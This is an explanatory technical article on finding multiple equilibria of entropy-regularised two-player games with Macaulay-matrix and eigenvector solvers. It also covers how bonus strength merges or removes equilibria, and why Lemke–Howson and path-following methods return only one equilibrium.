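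The pseudoinverse, which can be computed from the SVD, is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square or can't be inverted. It lets the solver use all 495 rows of *Z* for monomials up to degree 8 instead of choosing 81 suitable ones. The figure of 495 is consistent with the batch percentages in Gemp's results. Multiplying the pseudoinverse of this 495 × 81 matrix by the shifted rows gives an 81 × 81 matrix, *K*, whose eigenvalues are the values of *v*₁ at the 81 roots.

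Inverse iteration finds the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is closest to a trial value μ. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the inverse of *K* − μ*I* and rescales the result. The 3 × 3 companion matrix for Stag Hunt from earlier has eigenvalues 0, 2/3 and 1, so with a trial value of 0.6 the inverse has eigenvalues −1.67, 15 and 2.5. Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along the eigenvector for 2/3 at least six times as much as the rest, and after a few steps almost nothing else remains. Netlib's *Inverse Iteration*, a page in an online library of numerical software, notes that the method is much faster than multiplying by the original matrix when the trial value is very close to an eigenvalue. It adds that, in practice, each step solves a system of linear equations instead of computing the inverse. The scanning solver, however, computes a pseudoinverse at every trial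 value, again with the SVD.

At an equilibrium, *v*₁ lies between 0 and 1, so the solver tries 100 values in that range, each the cube root of a trial probability. For each one, it multiplies *Z* by the vector that inverse iteration returns, divides the product by its first entry and reads off the four unknowns. It keeps the result if the iteration has converged, the probabilities are valid and the same strategy pair isn't already on the list. Gemp's settings allow an error of 0.05 in the sum of the probabilities.

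The convergence check also removes most complex roots. Because *K* is a real matrix, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and both members of a pair are equally far from any real trial value. If such a pair is closest to the trial value, an iteration that starts from a real vector keeps changing direction and never converges.

### An SVD that reads a few rows at a time

The solver computes the SVD with a routine from *EigenGame Unloaded* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021). The routine treats the computation as a game in which each player controls one vector. A player's score is higher when the matrix stretches its vector more, and lower when its vector overlaps with those of the players before it. At equilibrium, the players' vectors are the leading singular vectors.

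The routine never needs the whole matrix at once. Since *M*ᵀ*M* is a sum over the rows of *M*, a random batch of rows gives an estimate that is correct on average. An earlier version of EigenGame divided by quantities estimated from the same batch, which biased its steps when batches were small. The 2021 version removes this division.

Gemp and colleagues prove that the routine converges to the correct vectors if the leading eigenvalues all differ and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The Chicken experiment meets neither condition, because its 81 leading eigenvalues all equal λ* and its listed step sizes are constant. The equal eigenvalues may do little harm, because any basis of the null space is sufficient. But the theorem doesn't cover this use, so the evidence that the routine works here comes from the experiments.

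### Three equilibria in Chicken

The exact solver found three valid solutions among the 81 roots. The table lists the probability of swerving in each solution and in the corresponding equilibrium of the original game. It also gives the exploitability of each regularised equilibrium in the original game.

| Original equilibrium (player 1, player 2) | Regularised equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
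| 1, 0 | 0.995, 0.107 | 0.026 |
| 0, 1 | 0.107, 0.995 | 0.026 |
| 0.667, 0.667 | 0.597, 0.597 | 0.021 |

All three are better approximations than uniform play (0.062) and the linear solution at τ = 1 (0.050), but they still differ visibly from the true equilibria. In the symmetric one, the drivers collide in about one encounter in six, compared with one in nine in the original game. In the other two, the driver who should always go straight swerves 10.7% of the time, while the driver who should always swerve does so 99.5% of the time. The bonus moves the first driver further because that driver loses only 0.2473 by swerving instead of going straight, while the other loses 0.495 by going straight instead of swerving.

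### How often did the scanning solver find all three?

Gemp ran the scanning solver 100 times at each of five batch sizes and counted a run as a success if it returned three distinct equilibria. He also measured the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the solver's strategies and the reference solutions. This distance is zero for identical probability distributions and increases the more they differ.

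| Batch size | Share of Macaulay rows | Steps for the null space | Steps for the pseudoinverse of the 495 rows | Found all three | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.013 |
| 500 | 59% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.013 |
| 400 | 48% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 81% | 0.016 |
| 200 | 24% | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 79% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 12% | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 91% | 0.014 |

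The distances are small. Under the usual definition with natural logarithms, a distance of 0.013 corresponds to a change of about 0.018 in a swerving probability of 0.597.

The success rates don't fall steadily as the batch shrinks, but Gemp also ran the smaller batches for far more steps and with a smaller step size. We therefore can't tell how the smallest batch would have done with the same number of steps as the full matrix. With 100 runs, a rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so 90% and 91% are indistinguishable, while the drop to about 80% is probably real.

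Small batches use less memory here but read more rows. To find the null space, the runs with batches of 100 read 500 million rows in total, compared with 84 million for the runs with the full matrix.

One run in ten failed even with all the rows. Missing data can't explain those failures, so the remaining possible causes are the random starting vectors, the limited number of steps and the choice of trial values. Gemp doesn't report how many equilibria the failed runs found. He regards the results at small batch sizes as the important finding because they show that approximate null spaces and pseudoinverses can retain enough information to locate equilibria. To his knowledge, nobody had previously solved polynomial systems with eigenvector routines that sample the matrix.

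### Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky

At 1/τ = 3, the exact solver found one regularised equilibrium in each of the other two games; the bonus is strong enough there to remove the rest. They are the ones from earlier, with probabilities of 0.544 and 0.456 for Bach and 0.358 for the stag. The scanning solver found these solutions in at least 90% of runs:

| Batch size | Bach–Stravinsky: success | Average distance | Stag Hunt: success | Average distance |
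|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.000 | 96% | 0.003 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.000 | 96% | 0.003 |
| 400 | 90% | 0.002 | 98% | 0.003 |
| 200 | 94% | 0.002 | 98% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.003 | 100% | 0.003 |

The rates are higher than in Chicken, but the task was easier because each run had to find only one solution. If a solver had a 97% chance of finding each of three equilibria, independently of the others, it would find all three in 91% of runs.

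A run counts as successful in these tables if it agrees with the regularised equilibria, which can be far from the equilibria of the original game. In Stag Hunt, 100% of runs succeeded by this measure, but each found a strategy pair with an exploitability of 0.109, worse than choosing actions by coin toss, and missed all three true equilibria. The Bach–Stravinsky solution has a lower exploitability, 0.042, but it approximates only the mixed equilibrium.

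Gemp writes that these experiments used the same settings as Chicken, which would include the weight of 0.5, but the listed equilibria satisfy the equations with a weight of 2. With a weight of 0.5, the solution for Bach–Stravinsky would be about 0.576 and 0.424, and the equations for Stag Hunt would have no valid solution at 1/τ = 3. The difference between three equilibria in Chicken and one in each of the other games therefore reflects both the different payoffs and a bonus four times as strong in the other games.

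Gemp reports that the exact solver returned three equilibria in both Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky when 1/τ was raised to 5, but lists no values for them and did not run the scanning solver at that setting. Solving the equations directly confirms this only in part. With a weight of 2, Bach–Stravinsky has three valid solutions at 1/τ = 5, but Stag Hunt has only one, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.201. With a weight of 0.5, Stag Hunt has two valid solutions, at 0.769 and 0.995, and a third root at about −0.004, which is not a valid probability. A program that tolerates small errors could count that root as an equilibrium, and it is close to the true equilibrium in which both hunters take the hare. But Bach–Stravinsky has only one valid solution with a weight of 0.5, so neither weight gives three in both games.

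### Larger games and other solvers

All the eigenvector experiments use games with two players and two actions each. Only the least-squares tests use larger games. Gemp reports no running times for the eigenvector solvers and doesn't compare them with other programs that compute equilibria or solve polynomial systems.

Games with three actions per player would be the natural next step. At 1/τ = 3, the full Macaulay matrix would need 10 GB, but a basis of its null space would need only 0.16 GB. Gemp suggests using null-space methods whose computation depends on the number of nonzero entries, and thinks the most efficient solver might use sampling only for the null space and exact linear algebra for everything after it. He chose EigenGame because it turns the computation back into a game and resembles a learning rule that neuroscientists consider plausible for the brain. The toolbox by Vermeersch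 and De Moor can already compute the null space without storing the Macaulay matrix.

Tests of that toolbox give some idea of how exact Macaulay methods compare with their main competitor, homotopy continuation. Homotopy continuation starts from a system with known roots and follows them as it gradually changes the equations into the ones to be solved. On 50 polynomial systems drawn at random from their test collection, Vermeersch and De Moor found that PHClab, a homotopy program, was the fastest on more than half, while their toolbox solved slightly more systems.

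## Why does a game with three equilibria keep only one under a strong entropy bonus?

An entropy bonus makes each player respond less sharply to the other. Without the bonus, a hunter in Stag Hunt switches from always taking the hare to always hunting stag as soon as the partner's probability of hunting stag passes 2/3. With the bonus, the hunter's probability of hunting stag rises gradually as the partner's does, and a stronger bonus makes the rise flatter. If the two players' response curves are flat enough, they can cross only once, and the game has a single equilibrium. For games with two actions per player, two short equations describe this, and we can use them to check Gemp's published results.

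### One equation per player

Let *p* be the probability that player 1 chooses their first action (swerve, stag or Bach) and *q* the probability that player 2 does. Let *D*₁(*q*) be the amount by which player 1's first action pays more than the second, and define *D*₂(*p*) for player 2 in the same way. When both players mix, each player's two adjusted payoffs are equal, which gives

*p*^τ − (1 − *p*)^τ = *D*₁(*q*)/γ

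*q*^τ − (1 − *q*)^τ = *D*₂(*p*)/γ.

The left side of the first equation rises from −1 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1 and is zero at *p* = 1/2. The right side is a straight line in *q*. Let *s* be the steepness of *D*, ignoring its sign. In each of Gemp's three games it is the same for both players:

| Game | *D*₁(*q*) | *D*₂(*p*) | *s* | *s*/γ for γ = 2 | *s*/γ for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
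| Chicken | 0.495 − 0.742*q* | 0.495 − 0.742*p* | 0.742 | 0.371 | 1.485 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.99*q* − 0.66 | 0.99*p* − 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 1.98 |
| Bach–Stravinsky | 1.65*q* − 0.66 | 1.65*p* − 0.99 | 1.65 | 0.825 | 3.3 |

As γ grows without limit, both right sides shrink to zero and both players choose each of their two actions with probability 1/2. Gemp and colleagues start their algorithm for very large games from this point because it is the only equilibrium when the bonus is infinitely strong.

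The thresholds and solutions below come from solving these two equations numerically, and a few lines of code can recheck the results. Gemp's paper on eigenvectors does not reduce the system to these equations.

### When only one equilibrium is possible

The slope of the left side is τ(*p*^(τ−1) + (1 − *p*)^(τ−1)). For τ below 1, the slope is smallest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals τ · 2^(2−τ). This minimum is 1.06 at 1/τ = 3, 0.84 at 1/τ = 4 and 0.70 at 1/τ = 5.

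If *s*/γ is below this number for both players, the game has at most one equilibrium in which both mix. Suppose there were two. If player 2's probability differs between them by some amount, the right side of player 1's equation differs by *s*/γ times that amount. The left side changes by more than *s*/γ for each unit of *p*, so player 1's probability must differ by less than player 2's. By the same argument, the second equation requires player 2's probability to differ by less than player 1's, which is a contradiction.

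Gemp's theory sets the weight γ to the number of actions, so γ = 2 in a two-player game with two actions each. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so *s* is always below 2 and *s*/γ is always below 1. The smallest slope is above 1 when 1/τ is 1, 2 or 3, so every such game has exactly one regularised equilibrium at those settings. With this weight, no solver could find three regularised equilibria in Stag Hunt or Bach–Stravinsky at 1/τ = 3.

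The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With γ = 2, it guarantees a single equilibrium in Stag Hunt up to 1/τ = 7, but the game still has only one at 1/τ = 17.

Some games have only one regularised equilibrium at any strength of bonus. In Matching Pennies, one player's response curve slopes up and the other's slopes down, so they can cross only once. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that zero-sum games with any number of actions also have only one equilibrium under a Shannon bonus, including games in which many players interact in pairs. The proof assumes there are two equilibria and, for each player, multiplies the difference in strategies by the difference in action payoffs. In these games the products add up to zero. By the equilibrium equations, their sum also equals the strength of the bonus times a measure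 of distance between the two equilibria, so the distance is zero and the two are the same.

For larger games outside this class, general guarantees exist but may require a very strong bonus. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a result by Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras that a common learning rule converges to a unique point in any finite game if the players randomise enough. In *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that their learning method converges at a steady rate when the weight of the Shannon bonus exceeds twice the total number of actions, and the same inequalities rule out a second equilibrium. For two players with two actions each, that means a weight above 8, whereas a slope argument like the one above needs only 0.5.

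### Two hills and a pass

We can picture how the equilibria disappear by combining both players' incentives into one function. In a potential game, there is a function whose value changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. All three of Gemp's games are potential games. For Stag Hunt, the function is

0.99*pq* − 0.66*p* − 0.66*q*.

If we think of the potential as a landscape over the unit square, the two pure equilibria are hilltops and the mixed equilibrium is the pass between them. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, note that adding the players' entropy bonuses to the potential gives a potential for the game with the bonus. They add that a potential game with the bonus can still have several equilibria, which makes convergence harder to prove than in zero-sum games. They use Shannon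 entropy, but the same addition works for the Tsallis bonus, because each player's bonus depends only on that player's own strategy.

The entropy bonus is largest at the centre of the square, where both players choose between their two actions with equal probability. A weak bonus moves the maxima of the original function inwards but leaves the saddle point between them. A strong enough bonus leaves a single maximum and no saddle point. The condition on *s*/γ ensures this because the bonus then curves downwards more strongly at every point than the original function curves upwards in any direction.

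Chicken has two equally high hills, and so does Bach–Stravinsky. As the bonus grows, both hilltops move towards the pass, and all three equilibria meet at the same moment. The table shows this for Chicken at 1/τ = 3:

| Weight γ | Equilibrium favouring player 2 (*p*, *q*) | Symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.995, 0.107 | 0.597 |
| 0.60 | 0.927, 0.216 | 0.590 |
| 0.68 | 0.716, 0.449 | 0.584 |
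| 0.70 | none | 0.583 |

The equilibrium favouring player 1 is the mirror image of the one in the table. The three equilibria meet at a weight of 0.690. Just before that, at 0.68, the solutions hardly resemble the pure equilibria they came from. The driver who always goes straight in the pure equilibrium now swerves 45% of the time. In Bach–Stravinsky at the same τ, the three equilibria meet at a weight of 1.55.

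Stag Hunt loses its equilibria differently because the two peaks of its potential have different heights. The potential is 0 when both hunters take the hare and −0.33 when both hunt stag. As the entropy bonus grows, the lower stag peak and the saddle point between the peaks approach each other, meet and vanish, while the hare peak remains. At 1/τ = 5, the saddle point and the stag peak are at 0.769 and 0.995 for a weight of 0.5, and at 0.863 and 0.937 for a weight of 0.65. They meet at about 0.901 when the weight reaches 0.663.

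The surviving equilibrium is the one that gives both hunters a lower payoff. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) describes the same pattern with the Shannon bonus, in which the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium after such a merger, whether or not it has the higher payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin. In Gemp's Stag Hunt that action is taking the hare, which yields 0.67 against such an opponent, while hunting stag yields 0.505. A strong bonus pushes each hunter towards a coin toss, which makes the hare the better choice for the other.

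### The same merger under a Shannon bonus

With a Shannon bonus of strength *T* (the temperature), the left side of player 1's equation becomes the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) and the right side becomes *D*₁(*q*)/*T*. The left side has slope 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is at least 4, so the game has only one equilibrium if *s* is below 4*T* for both players. Since *s* is below 2 for payoffs between 0 and 1, *T* = 0.5 is always enough.

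Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) derived this threshold in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, a study of learning. In their model, each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and chooses actions with higher estimates more often, while *T* controls how much the player experiments. Play always settles, and the resting points are the equilibria of the game with the Shannon bonus. If the players' slopes or temperatures differ, several resting points are possible only when the product of the two values of *s*/*T* is at least 16. When a symmetric game has three symmetric resting points, players who start near the middle one (the pass in the landscape picture) move away from it and settle at one of the other two (the hilltops).

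Kianercy and Galstyan also distinguish the two kinds of merger. In a coordination game, where the players want to match, all three equilibria meet at once only if the two probabilities in the mixed equilibrium add to 1 and *s*/*T* is the same for both players. Bach–Stravinsky satisfies both conditions at equal temperatures, because its probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. In most coordination games, as in Gemp's Stag Hunt, one equilibrium continues smoothly while the other two meet and vanish. The mixed equilibrium in Kianercy and Galstyan's Stag Hunt is at 2/5, compared with 2/3 in Gemp's, so stag is the risk-dominant choice and the equilibrium in which both hunt stag survives. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) places these mergers within catastrophe theory, which studies how gradual changes in a system's settings can make its resting points appear or vanish.

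For Gemp's payoffs, solving the Shannon equations gives three equilibria below a temperature of 0.408 in Bach–Stravinsky, 0.180 in Chicken and 0.106 in Stag Hunt. At every positive temperature below these values, all three equilibria are fully mixed because the Shannon bonus keeps every probability above zero.

These temperatures also help predict how Gemp's polynomial system behaves. When τ is small, *p*^τ − (1 − *p*)^τ is close to τ times the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a Tsallis bonus of weight γ acts like a Shannon bonus with *T* = γτ. With γ = 2, the three temperatures correspond to 1/τ of about 4.9, 11.1 and 18.9.

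A bonus can also create equilibria that have no counterpart in the original game. Kianercy and Galstyan found games with one Nash equilibrium that have three resting points over a middle range of temperatures when the players' temperatures differ. Only payoffs relative to temperature matter, so payoffs on different scales have the same effect as different temperatures. Suppose player 1's first action is always slightly better, by *D*₁(*q*) = 0.015 + 0.15*q*, while player 2 prefers their own first action only if player 1 chooses the first with probability above 0.8, so that *D*₂(*p*) = *p* − 0.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first actions. At *T* = 0.05 for both, the game has one equilibrium near the Nash equilibrium, at (0.960, 0.961), a second at (0.584, 0.013), and a third between them.

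The equilibrium at (0.584, 0.013) is far from the Nash equilibrium, yet its exploitability is only about 0.007. Player 1 would gain so little from the better action that even a weak entropy bonus outweighs it. If a solver returns three regularised equilibria with low exploitability, we can't conclude that the original game has three Nash equilibria.

### Which weight produced the published equilibria?

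*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) points out that the logit equations may have several solutions for given temperatures, but that one can easily go the other way and compute the temperatures from an equilibrium. The same works here: if we know *p* and *q*, then γ = *D*₁(*q*)/(*p*^τ − (1 − *p*)^τ). Applying this to the equilibria that Gemp lists for 1/τ = 3 gives:

| Game | Listed equilibrium (*p*, *q*) | Weight it implies |
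|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.995, 0.107 | 0.50 |
| Chicken | 0.597, 0.597 | 0.50 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.358, 0.358 | 2.00 |
| Bach–Stravinsky | 0.544, 0.456 | 1.98 |

The last figure is consistent with a weight of exactly 2, because rounding the probabilities to three decimals can change the result by about 2%. The 0.5 for Chicken matches the value in Gemp's configuration file.

With the weight of 2 used for the other games, Chicken also has one regularised equilibrium at 1/τ = 3, in which each driver swerves with probability 0.543. Gemp's results show three for Chicken only because the entropy bonus there was weaker.

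To get three equilibria at the full weight, one has to raise 1/τ, and the Macaulay matrix grows quickly. But a weight of 2 is higher than necessary, and with two actions a weight of 1 already keeps every equilibrium fully mixed. The table gives the lowest whole number 1/τ at which each game has three regularised equilibria, and the memory for the full Macaulay matrix:

| Game | 1/τ needed at γ = 2 | Memory | 1/τ needed at γ = 1 | Memory |
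|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach–Stravinsky | 5 | 350 MB | 2 | 0.14 MB |
| Chicken | 11 | 220 GB | 5 | 350 MB |
| Stag Hunt | 18 | 12 TB | 9 | 43 GB |

Halving the weight cuts the memory for Stag Hunt by a factor of more than 200 and keeps the guarantee. But the three solutions may not all be good approximations of the original equilibria. At γ = 2 and 1/τ = 18, the hunters go for the stag with probability 0.001, 0.853 or 0.913, compared with 0, 2/3 and 1 in the original game. The upper two solutions have only just appeared and are still close together.

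### Equilibria lost to the boundary

Weakening the bonus further can move an equilibrium to the boundary, where an action has probability zero and the polynomial equations generally don't hold. This happens under a Tsallis bonus because a player stops using the worse action once the payoff difference reaches γ.

*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) derives the same threshold for loss functions in machine learning, and shows that Shannon entropy has none.

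Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, explain this contrast intuitively. They model players whose payoffs include random shocks and who are optimistic about how the shocks to different actions combine. If the shocks are exponentially distributed, the players respond as they do under a Shannon bonus. These shocks have no upper limit, so even a poor action has some chance of having the highest payoff. If the shocks are uniform over a range of width γ, the players respond as they do under a Tsallis bonus with τ = 1. The shocks then cannot reverse a payoff difference larger than γ, so an action that is worse by more than γ has probability zero.

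In Stag Hunt, the equilibrium on the hare side reaches the boundary and becomes pure once the weight falls to 0.66. At 1/τ = 3, this happens before the stag equilibrium has appeared:

| Weight γ at 1/τ = 3 | Equilibria of Stag Hunt with the bonus | How many the equations can find |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.660 | one, in which both hunters mix | 1 |
| 0.463 to 0.660 | both always take the hare | 0 |
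| 0.330 to 0.463 | both always take the hare; two in which both mix | 2 |
| below 0.330 | both always take the hare; both always hunt stag; one in which both mix | 1 |

This is why the equations have no valid solution at Gemp's reduced weight of 0.5. The game with the bonus still has an equilibrium, in which both hunters always take the hare, but the polynomial system misses it, even though it is also an exact Nash equilibrium of the original game.

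At the same weight and 1/τ = 5, the invalid root at about −0.004 corresponds to the missing equilibrium. The best-response formula, which *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives in a form used in machine learning, replaces any negative number with zero before raising it to the power 1/τ. The polynomials omit this step, so they can have a root with a negative "probability".

The equilibria that remain under a weaker bonus are much better approximations. At 1/τ = 5, the only solution for Stag Hunt with γ = 2 has an exploitability of 0.093. With γ = 0.5, the solutions at 0.769 and 0.995 have exploitabilities of 0.023 and 0.002. A user who looks only at exploitability would therefore prefer the weaker bonus and see no sign that an equilibrium is missing.

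### How narrow is the range of suitable weights?

A polynomial solver finds three equilibria only if the bonus is weak enough to keep them apart and strong enough to keep them off the boundary. The two limits give a range of suitable weights for each game:

| Game | Weights with three valid solutions at 1/τ = 3 | At 1/τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.442 to 0.690 | 0.477 to 1.04 |
| Bach–Stravinsky | 0.948 to 1.55 | 0.984 to 2.35 |
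| Stag Hunt | none | 0.660 to 0.663 |

Gemp's weight for Chicken falls just inside the range. At 1/τ = 3, a solver would find one equilibrium if the weight were 0.4, three if it were 0.5, and one if it were 0.7. At 0.4 the two outer equilibria have moved to the boundary, and at 0.7 they have merged with the symmetric one. The output would look the same at both of these weights because the solver would return a single valid solution.

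The range for Stag Hunt at 1/τ = 5 is so narrow that nobody would find it by chance. Within it, players at the hare-side equilibrium hunt stag with a positive but practically zero probability. Raising 1/τ widens the range because the upper limit grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ, while the lower limit stays at 0.66.

Gemp reports three equilibria in both Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky at 1/τ = 5, but the paper doesn't give the weight. No single weight gives three in both games, because the ranges of weights that do so in each game don't overlap. A weight of 2 gives three only in Bach–Stravinsky, where the players choose Bach with probabilities (0.894, 0.811), (0.554, 0.446) or (0.189, 0.106), and a weight of 0.5 gives three in neither game. Either the runs used different weights or payoffs from one game to the other, or the count included points that are not valid solutions of the equations.

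## Why do Lemke–Howson, path-following and learning methods return one equilibrium?

With a strong entropy bonus, Stag Hunt has only one equilibrium. Many older methods solve the original game, which has three equilibria, but still return only one. Most of them follow a single path from a chosen starting point and stop where it ends. The best known is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which also gave the earlier proof that nondegenerate games have an odd number of equilibria.

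### Lemke–Howson on Stag Hunt

The algorithm tracks the best-response condition with labels, one for each action. In Stag Hunt, let labels 1 and 2 stand for player 1's stag and hare, and labels 3 and 4 for player 2's stag and hare. A strategy has the labels of the player's own unused actions and of the opponent's best responses to it. For example, if player 1 always hunts stag, the strategy has label 2, because player 1 doesn't use hare, and label 3, because player 2's best response is stag.

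| Strategy | Labels if player 1 uses it | Labels if player 2 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| always stag | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| always hare | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| stag with probability 2/3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| artificial starting point | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when all four labels appear, because a missing label means a player uses an action that isn't a best response. The artificial starting point, where neither player plays any action, also has all four labels.

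A player can move between two entries in their column if the entries share a label. Everything in between has only the shared label, so each move drops one label and picks up another. The algorithm starts at the artificial point and drops a label of our choice. If we choose label 1, it works as follows:

1. Player 1 drops label 1 and keeps label 2. This leads to "always stag", which adds label 3.
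2. Both players now have label 3, so player 2 drops it and keeps label 4. This also leads to "always stag", which adds label 1.

All four labels are present again, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium where both hunters hunt the stag. At every step, the duplicate label determines the next move, so the path never branches. It also cannot return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would need a third way in or out.

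We can also start from an equilibrium. The table shows where the path ends for each choice of first label:

| First label dropped | From the artificial point | From (stag, stag) | From (hare, hare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | (stag, stag) | artificial point | mixed equilibrium |
| 2 or 4 | (hare, hare) | mixed equilibrium | artificial point |

From the standard start, the algorithm finds either pure equilibrium, depending on the first label, but never the mixed one. Von Stengel also shows that in any nondegenerate game, a suitable first label leads to a given pure equilibrium in two moves.

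### The two ends of a path have opposite index

The mixed equilibrium cannot be reached because of its index, which is either +1 or −1. We compute the index from the inequalities behind the labels, which require that no probability is negative and that no action has a payoff above the player's maximum, rescaled to 1. Each label at an equilibrium marks an inequality that holds with equality. Following von Stengel, we put the coefficients of those that hold with equality into the columns of a square matrix, in the order of their labels, and take the sign of its determinant, reversing it if the number of labels is even. With this convention, the artificial point has index −1 in every game.

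In a nondegenerate game with two actions per player, every pure equilibrium has index +1. If all payoffs are positive, a mixed equilibrium has index +1 when the determinants of the two payoff matrices have opposite signs, and −1 when they have the same sign. In Stag Hunt both determinants are 0.6633, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. In Matching Pennies, if winning pays 2 and losing pays 1, the determinants are 3 and −3, so the only equilibrium, which is mixed, has index +1.

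The determinant also shows why the ends of a path differ. Each move leaves the boundary of one inequality and reaches that of another, while the others still hold with equality. The new inequality's coefficients therefore point the opposite way from the old one's along the direction of the move, so replacing the old column with the new one changes the determinant's sign. If the new label is a duplicate, we exchange two columns to restore the label order, which changes the sign back. The last move picks up the missing label and needs no exchange, so the sign at the end is the opposite of the sign at the start. In the two-move path above, the sign changes three times.

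The artificial point has index −1, so every equilibrium found from it has index +1 (see also McKelvey and McLennan, 1996, *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*). Since the paths pair up all the endpoints, a nondegenerate game has one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1. Such a game with three equilibria therefore has one that cannot be found from the artificial point, whatever the first label. In Chicken, Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky, this is the mixed equilibrium.

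### Restarting, and equilibria that no chain of paths reaches

Restarting Lemke–Howson from an equilibrium it has already found can reach more equilibria. Varga (2012) describes this method in *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson*, a project note for Gambit, an open-source program for computing equilibria. If dropping two different labels at the artificial point leads to different equilibria, we drop the second label from the first equilibrium. This path must end at a third equilibrium, because the second label's path from the artificial point ends at the second equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, label 1 leads to (stag, stag), label 2 leads to (hare, hare), and dropping label 2 from (stag, stag) leads to the mixed equilibrium.

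Restarts matter more as games grow. Each first label leads from the artificial point to only one equilibrium, so without restarts Lemke–Howson finds at most *m* + *n* equilibria in a game with *m* rows and *n* columns. If two players have four actions each and both receive 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, the game has 15 equilibria, eight of them with index +1, but the standard start reaches only the four pure ones. In this game, dropping an action's label adds the action to both players' supports, or removes it if it is already there, so a chain of restarts can build any support and find all 15 equilibria.

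In other games even restarts fail. Robert Wilson found an example with three actions per player, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. The following game matches the description of it in van den Elzen and Talman (1991), *A Procedure for Finding Nash Equilibria in Bi-Matrix Games*:

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
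| **Player 1: action 2** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: action 3** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria, and in each of them both players use the same strategy:

| Strategy of both players | Payoff to each | Index |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1 | +1 |

Dropping any of the six labels at the artificial point leads to the pure equilibrium. If we drop player 1's first label, for example, player 1 moves to action 1, player 2 responds with action 3, and player 1 then moves to action 3 as well. Dropping any label at the pure equilibrium leads back to the artificial point. For every label, a separate path joins the other two equilibria, so no chain of restarts reaches either of them, even though one gives both players twice the payoff of the pure equilibrium.

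McKelvey and McLennan note that the example still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on a coincidence in them. They also report that Shapley showed in 1981 how to alter a game so that its equilibria stay the same but the paths connect them differently. However, he gave no general method for making every equilibrium reachable. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 2002) lists several papers with similar observations, the earliest being *On the generation of all equilibrium points for bimatrix games* (Aggarwal, 1973).

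In *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, Savani constructs games in which the length of a Lemke–Howson path grows exponentially with the number of actions, even for the best choice of first label.

### Following a path from an easy problem to the game

*Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) places Lemke–Howson in a larger family of methods that gradually turn an easy problem into the one to be solved. Homotopy continuation for polynomial systems does the same, but the easy problem in Herings and Peeters's family has only one solution to follow.

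The solutions of all the intermediate problems typically form arcs and loops. Only one arc starts at the easy problem, and it ends at an equilibrium of the game. Every other arc connects two equilibria of the game. A method that follows the first arc therefore returns one equilibrium and does not show whether others exist.

For two-player games, the path can often consist of straight pieces, which a computer can follow exactly. With more players, the pieces generally curve, so software has to approximate either the path or the problem. *Semidefinite* games, in which strategies are matrices instead of lists of probabilities, have curved paths even with two players. *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (2025) extends the Lemke–Howson algorithm to these games by replacing the labels with conditions on eigenvalues.

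### Starting from the players' beliefs

Van den Elzen and Talman's method can start from almost any pair of strategies, which we can read as the players' initial beliefs about each other. At each point on the path, each player chooses a best response to an opponent who follows the initial strategy with probability *b* and otherwise plays a best response too. The path starts at *b* = 1, and when *b* reaches 0, the players are best responding to each other and so are in equilibrium.

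If the two hunters in Stag Hunt initially expect each other to hunt stag with probability 1/2, both respond by taking the hare. The probability of hunting stag then falls as *b*/2, and the path ends at (hare, hare). If both initially expect stag with probability above 2/3, the path ends at (stag, stag).

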